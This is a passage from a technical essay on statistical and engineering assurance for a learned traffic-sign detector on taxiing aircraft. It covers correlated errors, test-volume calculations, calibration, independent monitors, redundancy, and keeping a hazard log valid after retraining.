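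### Misses that come together

Images taken a fraction of a second apart show the same paint, sunlight and buildings. If peeling paint causes the network to miss one image, it will probably miss the next one too. The table compares four hypothetical networks that each miss 10% of images on average.

| How the misses are spread | Missed signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all signs, and independently in each image | 0.5 |
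| One sign in 1,000 missed in every image, the rest evenly | 10.5 |
| One sign in five missed in 30% of images, the others in 5% | 77 |
| One sign in ten missed in every image, the others never | 1,000 |

If the network misses one sign in 1,000 in every image of that sign, it misses signs about five times as often as the target allows. Those signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, too little to notice in a test with a tolerance of 1.2 points. The network with one hard sign in five does even worse, although it has a fair chance of recognising every sign. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect in programs that separate teams wrote for the same task. An input that one program fails on is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

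Pai accepts that the images are correlated, so the binomial model's condition of independence is not met. He defends the model by arguing that he uses it only to set requirements, and that these meet the safety objective by construction. He says that to verify them, developers must use realistic, correlated data and may not assume independence. He adds that random errors lie between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, and concludes that his requirements are the minimum needed to meet the safety objective.

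The verification rule resolves much of the objection. One of Pai's requirements is the target for missed signs itself, and developers who tested against it on enough whole approaches would discover the hard signs. The claim that the requirements meet the objective by construction is weaker, because the construction relies on independence. Three of the four networks in the table meet the 10% limit per image but fail the target.

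The limit per image is also not a strict minimum requirement, because a network that missed exactly six of the 12 images of each sign would miss half of all images but never miss a sign. The 10% figure is a sensible starting goal for developers, but the evidence that the alert is safe has to come from whole approaches to a sign.

### How much testing a target requires

Testing whole approaches requires the approaches to be independent of one another, but not the images within them. If the detector misses a sign with probability *p* on each approach, the chance that it completes *n* approaches without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. If *n* is chosen this way with *p* set to the limit, a detector whose miss probability is at or above the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here.

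| Target | Experience without failure needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 missed signs in 10,000, with the alert graded minor | 15,000 approaches |
| 2 missed signs in a million, with the alert graded major | 1.5 million approaches |
| 1 failure in a billion hours, for a catastrophic failure condition | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The target for the minor grade is achievable. The detector has little more than a second for each sign, so 15,000 approaches amount to about five hours of video. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each making five flights a day and passing two signs per flight, could record them in a month. But one month covers only one season's weather and sun angles, and the aircraft would pass the same signs repeatedly. Someone would also have to locate the signs without relying on the detector.

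A detector that meets the target can easily fail this test. If it misses 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the rate the target allows, it has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. Developers who want to allow for one miss need about 23,700 approaches for the same confidence. They must choose the number of approaches before testing starts, because testing until the result looks acceptable does not give that confidence.

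Testing alone cannot practically show that a system meets the failure-probability target for catastrophic failure conditions. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one failure in a billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which still seems a reasonable target for one critical system among many.

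Engineers have tried to reach such targets sooner by extrapolating. They test a program, correct each error as it appears, and use the growing intervals between failures to predict the reliability of the final version. The gains shrink quickly, because the errors that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system in which testing for almost 12 times as long raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli fitted a similar trend to an experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and that the last error alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

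These calculations don't depend on how developers made the software, and both papers concern ordinary programs. Littlewood and Strigini add that building the same function in hardware seldom helps, because a complex hardware design can contain mistakes too. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only relatively modest reliability claims can be scientifically justified.

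Developers of conventional software can support their case with other evidence, such as requirements traced to code that reviewers have read. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can justify very strong claims by itself. If a method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, and the assessors had no opinion of it beforehand, the standard formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a probability of 11 in 12 that the next project will succeed, which is encouraging but far from near-certainty. However, reviewers can also check a particular conventional program line by line, which they cannot do with a network's parameters. The safety argument for a learned component therefore depends more heavily on tests, which provide no stronger evidence for it than for any other software.

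### What prior belief can add

Assessors usually begin a test with some opinion about the result, and Bayesian methods combine that opinion, called the prior, with the evidence from the test. Littlewood and Strigini use these methods to examine how much the prior matters. An assessor with no initial opinion who sees a system run for any period without failure should give even odds that it will fail within another period of the same length. To believe that the median time to the next failure is a billion hours, that assessor would need to see a billion hours without one. In another of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude that the median is a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe it before testing begins.

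A full Bayesian calculation also requires a degree of belief in every possible failure rate, which nobody really has. Conservative Bayesian methods need only some of these beliefs from experts and assume the worst case for the rest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues formalise this reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

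In an invented example, an assessor is 90% sure that the sign detector misses no more than 1 sign in 10,000, and has no further opinion about its miss rate. For a test without failures, the least favourable assumption is that the miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if she is right and only just above the target of 2 in 10,000 if she is wrong, which makes the two cases hard to tell apart. After *n* approaches without a miss, the odds that the detector meets its target are 9 × e^(*n*/10,000) to 1. They reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 7,500 approaches, half as many as the simple test requires.

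An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 29,400 approaches, nearly twice as many as in the simple test. The method therefore reduces testing only for assessors who already have good grounds for confidence, and they must state how confident they are.

Grounds for confidence are harder to find for a learned component than for a short conventional program. A short program may contain no errors, and *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis on conservative Bayesian reasoning, treats an assessor's belief in that possibility as evidence. But hardly anyone would give a camera-based detector much chance of recognising every sign it meets. Confidence in the detector would have to come mainly from earlier versions, and networks trained by the same procedure can fail on different scenes. The thesis acknowledges that its results can be extremely conservative, but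 suggests that they may still be useful as a warning to engineers and regulators who face claims based on looser reasoning.

### Adjusting test results for doubtful data

The calculations so far take the test data at face value, but labels can be wrong and the test images may leave out conditions that occur in service. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic to include such doubts. In this system, an opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For *r* passed tests and *s* failed ones, the three parts are:

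- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Assessors form a separate opinion about whether the evidence can be trusted. They multiply the belief and disbelief from the tests by their belief that the evidence can be trusted, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution, from which they can calculate a range for the true pass rate.

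Herd and Burton trained a network to recognise traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. With the small sample as the only source of uncertainty, the lower end of the 95% range was 95.6%. It fell to 94% when they also allowed for imperfect calibration, meaning that the network's confidence scores did not quite match how often it was right. Finally, they allowed for the possibility that the test images might have missed some of the specified combinations of conditions, such as rain at night. The lower end was then 91% if the images covered 99% of the combinations, and 70% if they covered 90%.

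The same formulas also apply to a larger invented test in which the sign detector's network recognises the sign in 39,800 of 40,000 images. An audit of 1,000 labels finds 990 correct, which gives a belief of 0.988 in the labels. The test images cover 90 of 100 listed combinations of light, weather and distance, which gives a belief of 0.882 in their coverage.

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Lower end of 95% range |
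|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 99.4% |
| Adjusted for labelling errors | 0.983 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 96.9% |
| Adjusted for missing conditions as well | 0.867 | 0.004 | 0.128 | 77% |

Pai requires the network to recognise the sign in at least 90% of images. The results meet that requirement comfortably until the assessors allow for the missing conditions. After both adjustments, the 40,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 14 tests with perfect data. Running a million more tests of the same kind would barely change this, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the data.

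The percentages are less reliable. If 1% of the labels are wrong, about 400 images are affected. Even if all of them were uncounted misses, the pass rate would be 98.5%, so the adjusted figure of 96.9% looks too pessimistic. The team could also correct the labels.

The adjustment for missing conditions counts all combinations equally, so it can be wrong in either direction. The ten missing combinations hardly matter if they make up 0.1% of what the aircraft meets. But if they make up 40% and the network fails in all of them, it recognises the sign in fewer than 60% of images, well below the supposed lower end of 77%. An assessor would learn more by estimating how often each combination occurs and testing the common ones. Herd and Burton call for empirical studies of how well their distributions capture the statistical uncertainty.

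### Which doubts become numbers

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopts a scale of uncertainty that helps explain why some of these numbers are more dependable than others. The bottom of the scale covers chance variation and the limited precision of measurements, which statistics handles well. The middle covers doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid, where subjective probabilities may help. At the top, assessors cannot assume they know the structure of the problem and can no longer make reliable numerical statements. The table applies the scale to the sign detector.

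| Doubt | Number available | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenes the camera will meet | Probability of each type of scene | The mix of scenes will stay the same |
| Too few tests | Confidence limit | The approaches are independent and typical |
| Wrong labels | Error rate from an audit | The auditors notice what the labellers missed |
| Conditions absent from the tests | Share of listed conditions covered, weighted by frequency | The list contains the conditions that matter |
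| Triggering conditions nobody has thought of | None | Margins and other protections will be enough |

Pai's calculation also assumes that the camera works and is properly calibrated, that no other object in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, and that the images reach the software uncorrupted. He notes that the miss rate may drift if operating conditions change.

An assumption can matter more than the number that depends on it. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide a safety claim into how well the system performs when its assumptions hold and how well it performs when they do not. In terms of ordinary probability:

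Pr(miss) = Pr(assumptions hold) × Pr(miss if they hold) + Pr(assumptions fail) × Pr(miss if they fail)

Suppose the detector's assumptions hold in 99% of approaches, where it misses 2 signs in 10,000, exactly its target. In the remaining 1%, it misses half the signs, perhaps because the lens is dirty. Overall, it misses 52 signs in 10,000, 26 times the target, and 50 of those misses occur when the assumptions are false. Improving the network's performance with a clean lens would remove at most two of the 52. To reduce the others, engineers would have to keep the lens clean, make the network cope with dirt, or detect the dirt in time to warn the crew that the alert is unavailable.

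## Model uncertainty estimates and independent monitors in operation

In the example where a dirty lens spoils 1% of approaches, a timely warning on 90% of those approaches would reduce the signs that the detector misses without warning from 52 to about 7 in 10,000. The warning could come from the network, as a report of low confidence, or from equipment that does not depend on the network.

### Two meanings of "epistemic"

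Machine learning researchers divide predictive uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, terms that safety engineers use more broadly. *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the aleatoric part to noise in the data, such as sensor errors, and the epistemic part to the model's limitations and gaps in its training data. For safety assessors, epistemic uncertainty also includes things the model has no information about, such as whether the labels are right and how crews respond to an alert.

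A network's predictive uncertainty can be low even when its assessors know its answer is wrong. Suppose the labellers marked half-hidden signs as "no sign", and an audit later found the mistake. The network still gives a half-hidden sign only a 1% probability of being a sign, but the assessors know exactly why it is wrong.

Suppose the network's probability stays near 50% for every sign at one junction. The light, paint and distance are all within the range the team tested, and nothing in the hazard log explains the result. The model's output shows low confidence, but the cause is an unknown uncertainty for the assessors. This result is a good reason to open an uncertainty record. High confidence wouldn't justify closing one, because the network's confidence was also high for the half-hidden signs.

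### How models estimate their own doubt

A classifier's last step turns its internal scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 4 for "sign" and 0 for "no sign" become a probability of 98% for "sign". The probabilities are well calibrated if 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually group answers of similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

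Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the network's raw scores by one number chosen on a separate set of labelled images. With two possible answers, dividing by 2 lowers a confidence of 98% to 88%. The top-scoring answer stays the same, so the network makes as many mistakes as before.

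A model's confidence may not show which of its outputs are wrong, even if the model is well calibrated. A network that is correct on 90% of images and reports 90% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but the crew cannot use that confidence to tell which images it got wrong.

**Ensembles** compare several networks trained for the same task, usually from different random seeds. The system runs an image through all of them and averages their probabilities. The spread also matters, as four networks and three invented images show:

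| Image | Probabilities of "sign" | Average | Total doubt (bits) | Doubt from disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred sign | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unusual sign | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Half-hidden sign, wrongly labelled in training | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average probability, which is highest when both answers are equally likely. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the uncertainty that comes from their disagreement, which researchers treat as epistemic. The four networks agree about the half-hidden sign because they were all trained on the same wrong labels. Ensembles are not generally guaranteed to detect errors, and their usefulness depends on how differently their members fail.

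**Bayesian methods** replace the single set of adjustable numbers with a probability distribution over all possible sets, given the training data, and average the model's answers over that distribution. If the assumed form of the model and the initial beliefs about its numbers were correct, this would be the right way to express the remaining doubt. But the exact calculation requires far too much computation for a deep network, so developers approximate it. One approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through a trained network many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary.

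The choice of approximation can greatly change the uncertainty estimate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports average epistemic uncertainty for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The average was 0.042 with a restricted approximation and 0.190 with a fuller one, so a threshold chosen for one would be meaningless for the other.

**Conformal prediction** gives a set of possible answers instead of a degree of confidence, and it has a mathematical guarantee. Developers set aside, say, 999 labelled images that they did not use for training. For each image, they calculate how badly the correct label fits the network's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the network gave that label. They sort these scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. For a new image, the system reports every label whose score does not exceed the threshold,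 which may be "sign", "no sign", both or neither.

The reported set contains the right label at least 99% of the time, however poor the network, provided that the new image and the 999 are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. The guarantee is an average over all images. If fewer than 1% of images contain a sign, the system could leave "sign" out of the set for every one of them and still be right 99% of the time. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for images with signs, but the new guarantee is still an average over all signs and may not hold for signs in low sun. The guarantee also fails when the aircraft moves to an airport unlike those in the 999 images.

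**Detectors of unfamiliar inputs** look for such a change. A common type compares the network's internal description of a new image with those of the training images, and flags the new image if the nearest ones are too far away. Developers set the threshold distance so that the detector flags, for instance, 1% of familiar images. They can estimate this false alarm rate well, but they cannot guarantee what share of unfamiliar images the detector will flag, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar. A detector that uses the network's description may also fail to distinguish two images that differ only in a feature the network has learned to ignore.

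*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) combines a check that the surroundings are known with a check that the driving function is working correctly. Separating the two is useful because errors can occur in familiar surroundings, and a network can be right in unfamiliar ones.

Assessors can also put some of their own knowledge into the estimate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do this for their self-parking car by combining model and data uncertainty with live measurements of conditions such as rain, fog and light. In fog, the car can then lower its confidence even if the object detector's output looks certain. This brings the two meanings of "epistemic" closer together, but only for conditions that the assessors have already listed and the car can measure.

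### Calibration under changed conditions

Temperature scaling works well as long as conditions stay the same. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it cut the calibration error of a ResNet-50 classifier from 4.16% to 1.14% on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on models for satellite images after adding artificial cloud. One model's calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after, so its confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points. The developers had chosen the temperature using clear images, which don't show how far accuracy falls under cloud.

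*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that correction methods of this kind improved calibration under mild changes, but under severe changes could leave models worse calibrated than they would have been without correction.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied naturally occurring changes in images, because artificial damage may not resemble what happens in service. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them under changes such as a different hospital scanner, laboratory or geographical region. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members in both familiar and changed conditions. Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

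Single models also became better calibrated in unfamiliar conditions when photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, were added to the calibration images. A set of textures about a tenth the size of the calibration set was usually enough. This probably works because the textures push the correction towards lower confidence everywhere, which is right when accuracy has fallen. But on several tasks the same models became worse calibrated in familiar conditions. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

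These results support using an ensemble for the sign detector, although it would have to run several networks in the second or so available. Relying on the ensemble's confidence at an untested airport is not supported, because *Beyond Accuracy* found that ensembles removed only part of the error under cloud. The team would need to measure calibration at airports left out of both training and calibration, and even good results there would not cover every later change.

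### Separating the two kinds of predictive uncertainty

If a model could reliably separate uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by a lack of training data, engineers would know whether to buy a better camera or collect more images. Experimental results are mixed on whether models can do this. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found that estimates of the two usually rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of up to 91% in one Bayesian model. The correlation fell when the researchers removed the most uncertain cases, which they took as a sign that the models had learned to distinguish the two, although removing extreme cases tends to lower a correlation in any data.

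In object tracking, by contrast, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, with similarly small values for other models and video datasets. The aleatoric estimate correlated moderately with actual errors (0.48). The epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 for the smallest version of a detector to 0.24 for the largest. This may mean that larger models represent images better, but making a model larger does not add the scenes missing from its training data.

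Correlation alone cannot show whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Valid estimates of the two may rise together because rare scenes are often also dark or blurred, and estimates may be uncorrelated because they are meaningless. A better test is to change one source of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other changes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* proposes such a measure, the percentage by which the epistemic estimate rises when the aleatoric one rises by 1%. Some common methods do not try to separate the two. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) notes that Monte Carlo dropout combined with the entropy of the average prediction gives only the total uncertainty.

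The crew of a taxiing aircraft can manage without the distinction. They need to know that the alert is currently unreliable, whatever the reason, and engineers can test for the cause later.

### Protection that does not depend on the model

Engineers have traditionally limited the damage that a component can do when they do not fully trust it. Drawing on long experience with critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another part of the system must usually compensate, for example a guard that checks the component's behaviour in operation. They criticise safety measures that only adjust the AI model, because safety then still depends on the component that is not trusted.

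A process plant uses a separate trip system for this purpose, such as the storage tank's automatic shut-off, which has its own sensor, logic and valve. Nuclear plants set limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow, which are easier to measure than the detailed state of the core. The equivalent in aviation is runtime assurance, which ASTM International covers in its standard practice F3269. A monitor compares the aircraft's state with a safe boundary. If the aircraft gets too close, a switch transfers control from the complex function to a simpler backup. Engineers must set the boundary so that the backup has time to act.

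These guards have a large advantage when the causes of a hazard are unknown. The tank's shut-off responds to a high level whether the cause is a stuck valve, a software mistake or a learned controller in an unforeseen situation. A complete list of causes is less urgent if assessors can measure how close the hazard itself is.

A guard for the No Entry alert could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of closed taxiways. Suppose the camera system and the map system each miss 1 closed taxiway in 100, and either can warn the crew. If their failures are independent, both miss the same closed taxiway once in 10,000, half the target rate of 2 in 10,000. The team could also test each system separately, which would take about 370 approaches without a miss for each system, compared with 15,000 for the combination. The figure of 370 allows for the chance that either test gives a misleading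 result.

Suppose that construction work disrupts both systems. The fences and machinery cause the network to miss a closure that the map does not yet show. If this makes both fail together on 1 approach in 1,000, they miss about 11 closed taxiways in 10,000, more than five times the target, although each still misses only 1 in 100 on its own. A test of 370 approaches would probably include no such construction.

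Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for this effect. If two systems each fail with a small probability *p*, and their failures have a correlation *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always fail together), then:

Pr(both fail) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

| Correlation between failures | Closed taxiways missed by both, in 10,000 | Improvement over one system |
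|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 2 | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 times |
| 0.6 | 60 | 1.7 times |

The last row is plausible for two networks that do the same job. Gottschalk et al. trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, and found correlations between their errors of 0.57 to 0.74. Different network designs or starting values made almost no difference to the correlation, but training on separate images lowered it somewhat.

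They also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how doubtful the networks were. The correlation was at least 0.99 in the most confident group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the most doubtful. A second network therefore helped least where the first was confidently wrong. Some of those shared errors may have been correct answers marked wrong because the test images were mislabelled.

Extra training to make the networks fail on different images reduced the correlation between their failures but made each network less accurate. Giving them views of an object from different directions, as a simplified stand-in for different sensors, also reduced it, though not enough to make the failures independent. These were simple experiments, and their results do not carry over directly to cameras and radar. They do show that assessors cannot assume two networks fail independently just because developers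 trained them separately.

### BMW's hundredfold saving

BMW relied on redundancy to support the approval of its Personal Pilot L3, which drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a simplified example. A car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. A false detection or a miss by one sensor alone therefore doesn't change whether the car brakes.

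The three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 representative encounters. To allow for the small number of misses, the calculation adds 1 to each count and 2 to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

Pr(no braking) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

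If engineers tested only the whole car, they would need roughly 100,000 successful stops in a row to reach the same estimate, instead of the 1,000 encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this because the sensors work on different physical principles, and they describe the assumption as part of a first analysis. They also ignore other uncertainties in the example, assume that the 1,000 encounters are representative, and warn that they chose the numbers in their paper for clarity, which makes them less realistic. The hundredfold figure illustrates the method and was not measured in the BMW project.

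A rare shared cause of failure would make the calculated rate too low. Suppose heavy spray hides the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar in 1 encounter in 10,000. The car would then fail to brake in about 11 encounters in 100,000, ten times the calculated rate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including none with such spray.

The rest of BMW's method includes shared causes that engineers know about. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. Werling and colleagues warn that treating the two effects as independent could understate the risk.

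Gottschalk et al. calculate that showing statistically that the correlation between failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. For the No Entry alert, their formula gives about 13,500 approaches, compared with 15,000 for the direct test. The reduction in testing therefore has to come from an engineering argument that the systems fail for different reasons.

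To argue that two conventional components, such as pumps, are independent, engineers already trace the power supplies, pipes and maintenance crews they share. For learned components, engineers must also trace shared training images, labels, pretrained networks and image preparation. It is much easier to find out whether two networks were trained on the same images than whether they rely on the same shortcut.

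### Where independent protection fails

A guard needs a safe state to fall back on. Closing a tank's inlet usually provides one. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system that also has one, because a limiter prevents violent steering without perceiving the road and the driver can correct the gentle errors that remain. This no longer works when the driver stops watching, because the car then has to detect the danger and respond by itself.

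Stopping is not always safe. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a car on a fast motorway once every 1,000 hours, and 1 such stop in 1,000 leads to a collision. False stops would then cause one collision per million hours, which assessors must weigh against the accidents the monitor prevents. The No Entry alert has an easier fallback, a message that the alert is unavailable, but this works only if pilots then look out for signs themselves.

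Some safety monitors rely on the component whose errors they should catch. In the parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe, the emergency brake acts when the object detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake can protect against an error in path planning, but if the detector misses a pedestrian, the car neither slows down nor triggers the brake. An ultrasonic sensor could provide some independent protection because it measures distance without recognising the object, although it might also stop the car for harmless objects such as a plastic bag.

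A float can measure a dangerously high level in a tank, but no equally simple device can replace reading a sign, because a closed taxiway differs from an open one mainly in what signs or maps indicate. A map can replace the camera only for closures that somebody has entered in it. The more a task depends on interpretation, the harder it is to build a monitor that does not have to interpret the same scene.

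A simple and reliable monitor may also enforce the wrong boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to flaws in the requirements themselves, and cite the 737 MAX. A monitor is far easier to verify than a network, but its designers still have to decide what counts as dangerous.

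False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A system that examines ten images a second during a 15-minute taxi processes 9,000 images. If a detector of unfamiliar inputs flags 1% of familiar images, it will raise about 90 false flags on an ordinary taxi. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce the number of warnings, but by less than it would if successive images did not resemble each other.

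People switch off equipment that warns them too often. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing more than 220 people. Air traffic control there had a system that warned controllers when aircraft flew too low, but the FAA had blocked its warnings over nearly all of the area it covered because so many were false. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed this among the contributing causes of the accident. Uber's engineers had added the braking delay in the Tempe test car for a similar reason.

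The team can measure the false alarm rate of the sign detector's monitor before the aircraft enters service, because it can collect as many familiar scenes as it needs. It can then raise the threshold until crews find the warnings tolerable. Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar scenes, and the team has no comparable way to measure how many.

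## Keeping the hazard log valid after retraining and in service

A test result or monitor threshold applies to one version of the network in one set of conditions. Assessors use the hazard log to track whether each result or threshold still applies.

### How a log entry opens, closes and reopens

Suppose a study of the storage tank that fills from a pipeline finds that the inlet valve could stick open. An engineer opens an entry under the hazard "overfilled tank" and records the cause, severity, safeguards and owner. The entry stays open while the owner installs and tests the automatic shut-off. Someone with the authority to accept the risk, preferably not the person who did the work, then reviews the evidence and closes the entry. The valve can still stick, but the company now considers the risk acceptable.

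The company reopens a closed entry when something undermines the evidence for closing it. The shut-off may fail its yearly test, another site may report that the same valve jams in cold weather, or the company may decide to store a different liquid. The company can review its own decisions before carrying them out, but it can't plan when another site will report a problem.

Process plants call this review management of change. US rules for highly hazardous chemicals require the operator to set out a change's technical basis, its effect on safety, its duration and who must authorise it. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification. The review is meant to prevent accidents like the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without proper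 design calculations. The pipe failed and released a cloud of flammable vapour.

Aircraft makers carry out a change impact analysis. Engineers start from the changed item, follow its links to requirements, code and tests, and repeat the checks on whatever the change could affect. They keep the earlier evidence for everything else. After delivery, under the process of continued airworthiness, operators report faults, the manufacturer investigates them, and the regulator can order every operator to inspect or modify the aircraft.

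Both industries save work by assuming that engineers can tell what a change leaves alone.

### What retraining does to closed entries

Suppose the sign detector misses signs in low sun, so the team adds low-sun images and retrains the network. The new network is not a replacement in kind, even though it has the same design, inputs and specification as the old one. Training has changed nearly all of its adjustable numbers, and any of them can influence the answer to any image. The extra images might make the network rely less on the red disc, which glare washes out, and more on the edge of the white bar, which peeling paint breaks up. The team would then have fixed the low-sun problem but brought back an earlier problem with worn signs.

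A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured such flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). When they replaced the image classifier ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from about 30% to 25%. The new model corrected the old one's errors on roughly 10% of the test pictures but made new errors on about 4%. They reduced the flips by giving extra weight in training to pictures that the old model had classified correctly, but some remained.

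Further training of the same network or a change of random seed can have a similar effect. After further training, the detector that Bui and colleagues tested improved at its specialised task but located fewer unfamiliar objects.

None of these experiments involved a safety function with a hazard log. ResNet also classified images into 1,000 classes, so 4% is not an estimate for a detector that only distinguishes "sign" from "no sign". Even so, a better average score does not show that every closed entry is still valid.

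Retraining does not affect every entry in the log. The entry for moisture in the camera's connector can stay closed because it relies on a seal and an inspection. The team needs to recheck the entries whose closing evidence came from running the network. Ordinary software updates can also revive old faults, so developers repeat earlier tests after a change. But a programmer can often show that a change to the code that counts positive images cannot affect the code that converts the video. No comparable argument is available to show that changing one part of what a network has learned will leave another part unaffected.

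However, the team can recheck entries quickly. A frozen network is deterministic, so they can store the recordings used to close an entry and replay them through each new version. Replaying 1,500 approaches to a sign would take about half an hour at normal speed, whereas a plant owner cannot rerun ten winters of valve operation.

Replay becomes weaker evidence about how the network handles other worn signs if developers keep retraining until it passes. They are then selecting a network that suits the replayed recordings, even if they never train on them. Each release therefore also needs some recordings that the developers have not seen.

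### Changes outside the model

Entries can also become invalid even if the network hasn't changed. Machine learning engineers use the term "drift" for changes over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between those inputs and the right answers.

| What changes | Example for the sign detector | Who is likely to know first | What needs rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The team retrains it with low-sun images | The developers | Entries closed by tests of the network |
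| The environment | An airport installs signs with a different surface | The airport | Entries whose tests used the old signs |
| Use by people | Pilots begin to rely on the alert | The airline's training staff | The reason for grading a missing alert minor |

In terms of Pai's definition of failure probability, retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong, and a new airport changes how often each input occurs. A change in pilots' habits may affect neither, but it can make a missed sign more dangerous. A team that watches only the miss rate would overlook such a change.

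The developers can hold back a new model until they have checked it, but an airport may not know that its new signs affect anyone's software. So the log has to name the people who would tell the team about such a change, as well as the technical event that would reopen an entry.

### What an entry has to hold

A conventional entry usually identifies equipment by part number and software by version, but an entry for a learned component needs a longer list. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, calls for configuration control over data, algorithm development, third-party code and AI tools as well as hardware and software. The longer list is needed because a new version of the program that shrinks the images can change the network's outputs even if nobody has changed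 the network.

The suspicion that the network misses worn signs was first recorded as an uncertainty. In this hypothetical continuation, the team has since confirmed the problem, improved the network and closed the resulting hazard log entry. The team then retrains the network to deal with low sun.

| Field | When the team closes the entry | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
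| Data | Training set 7, labelling rules 2 | Training set 8, labelling rules 2 |
| Other software | Image conversion 1.4; 6 positives out of 12 | Unchanged |
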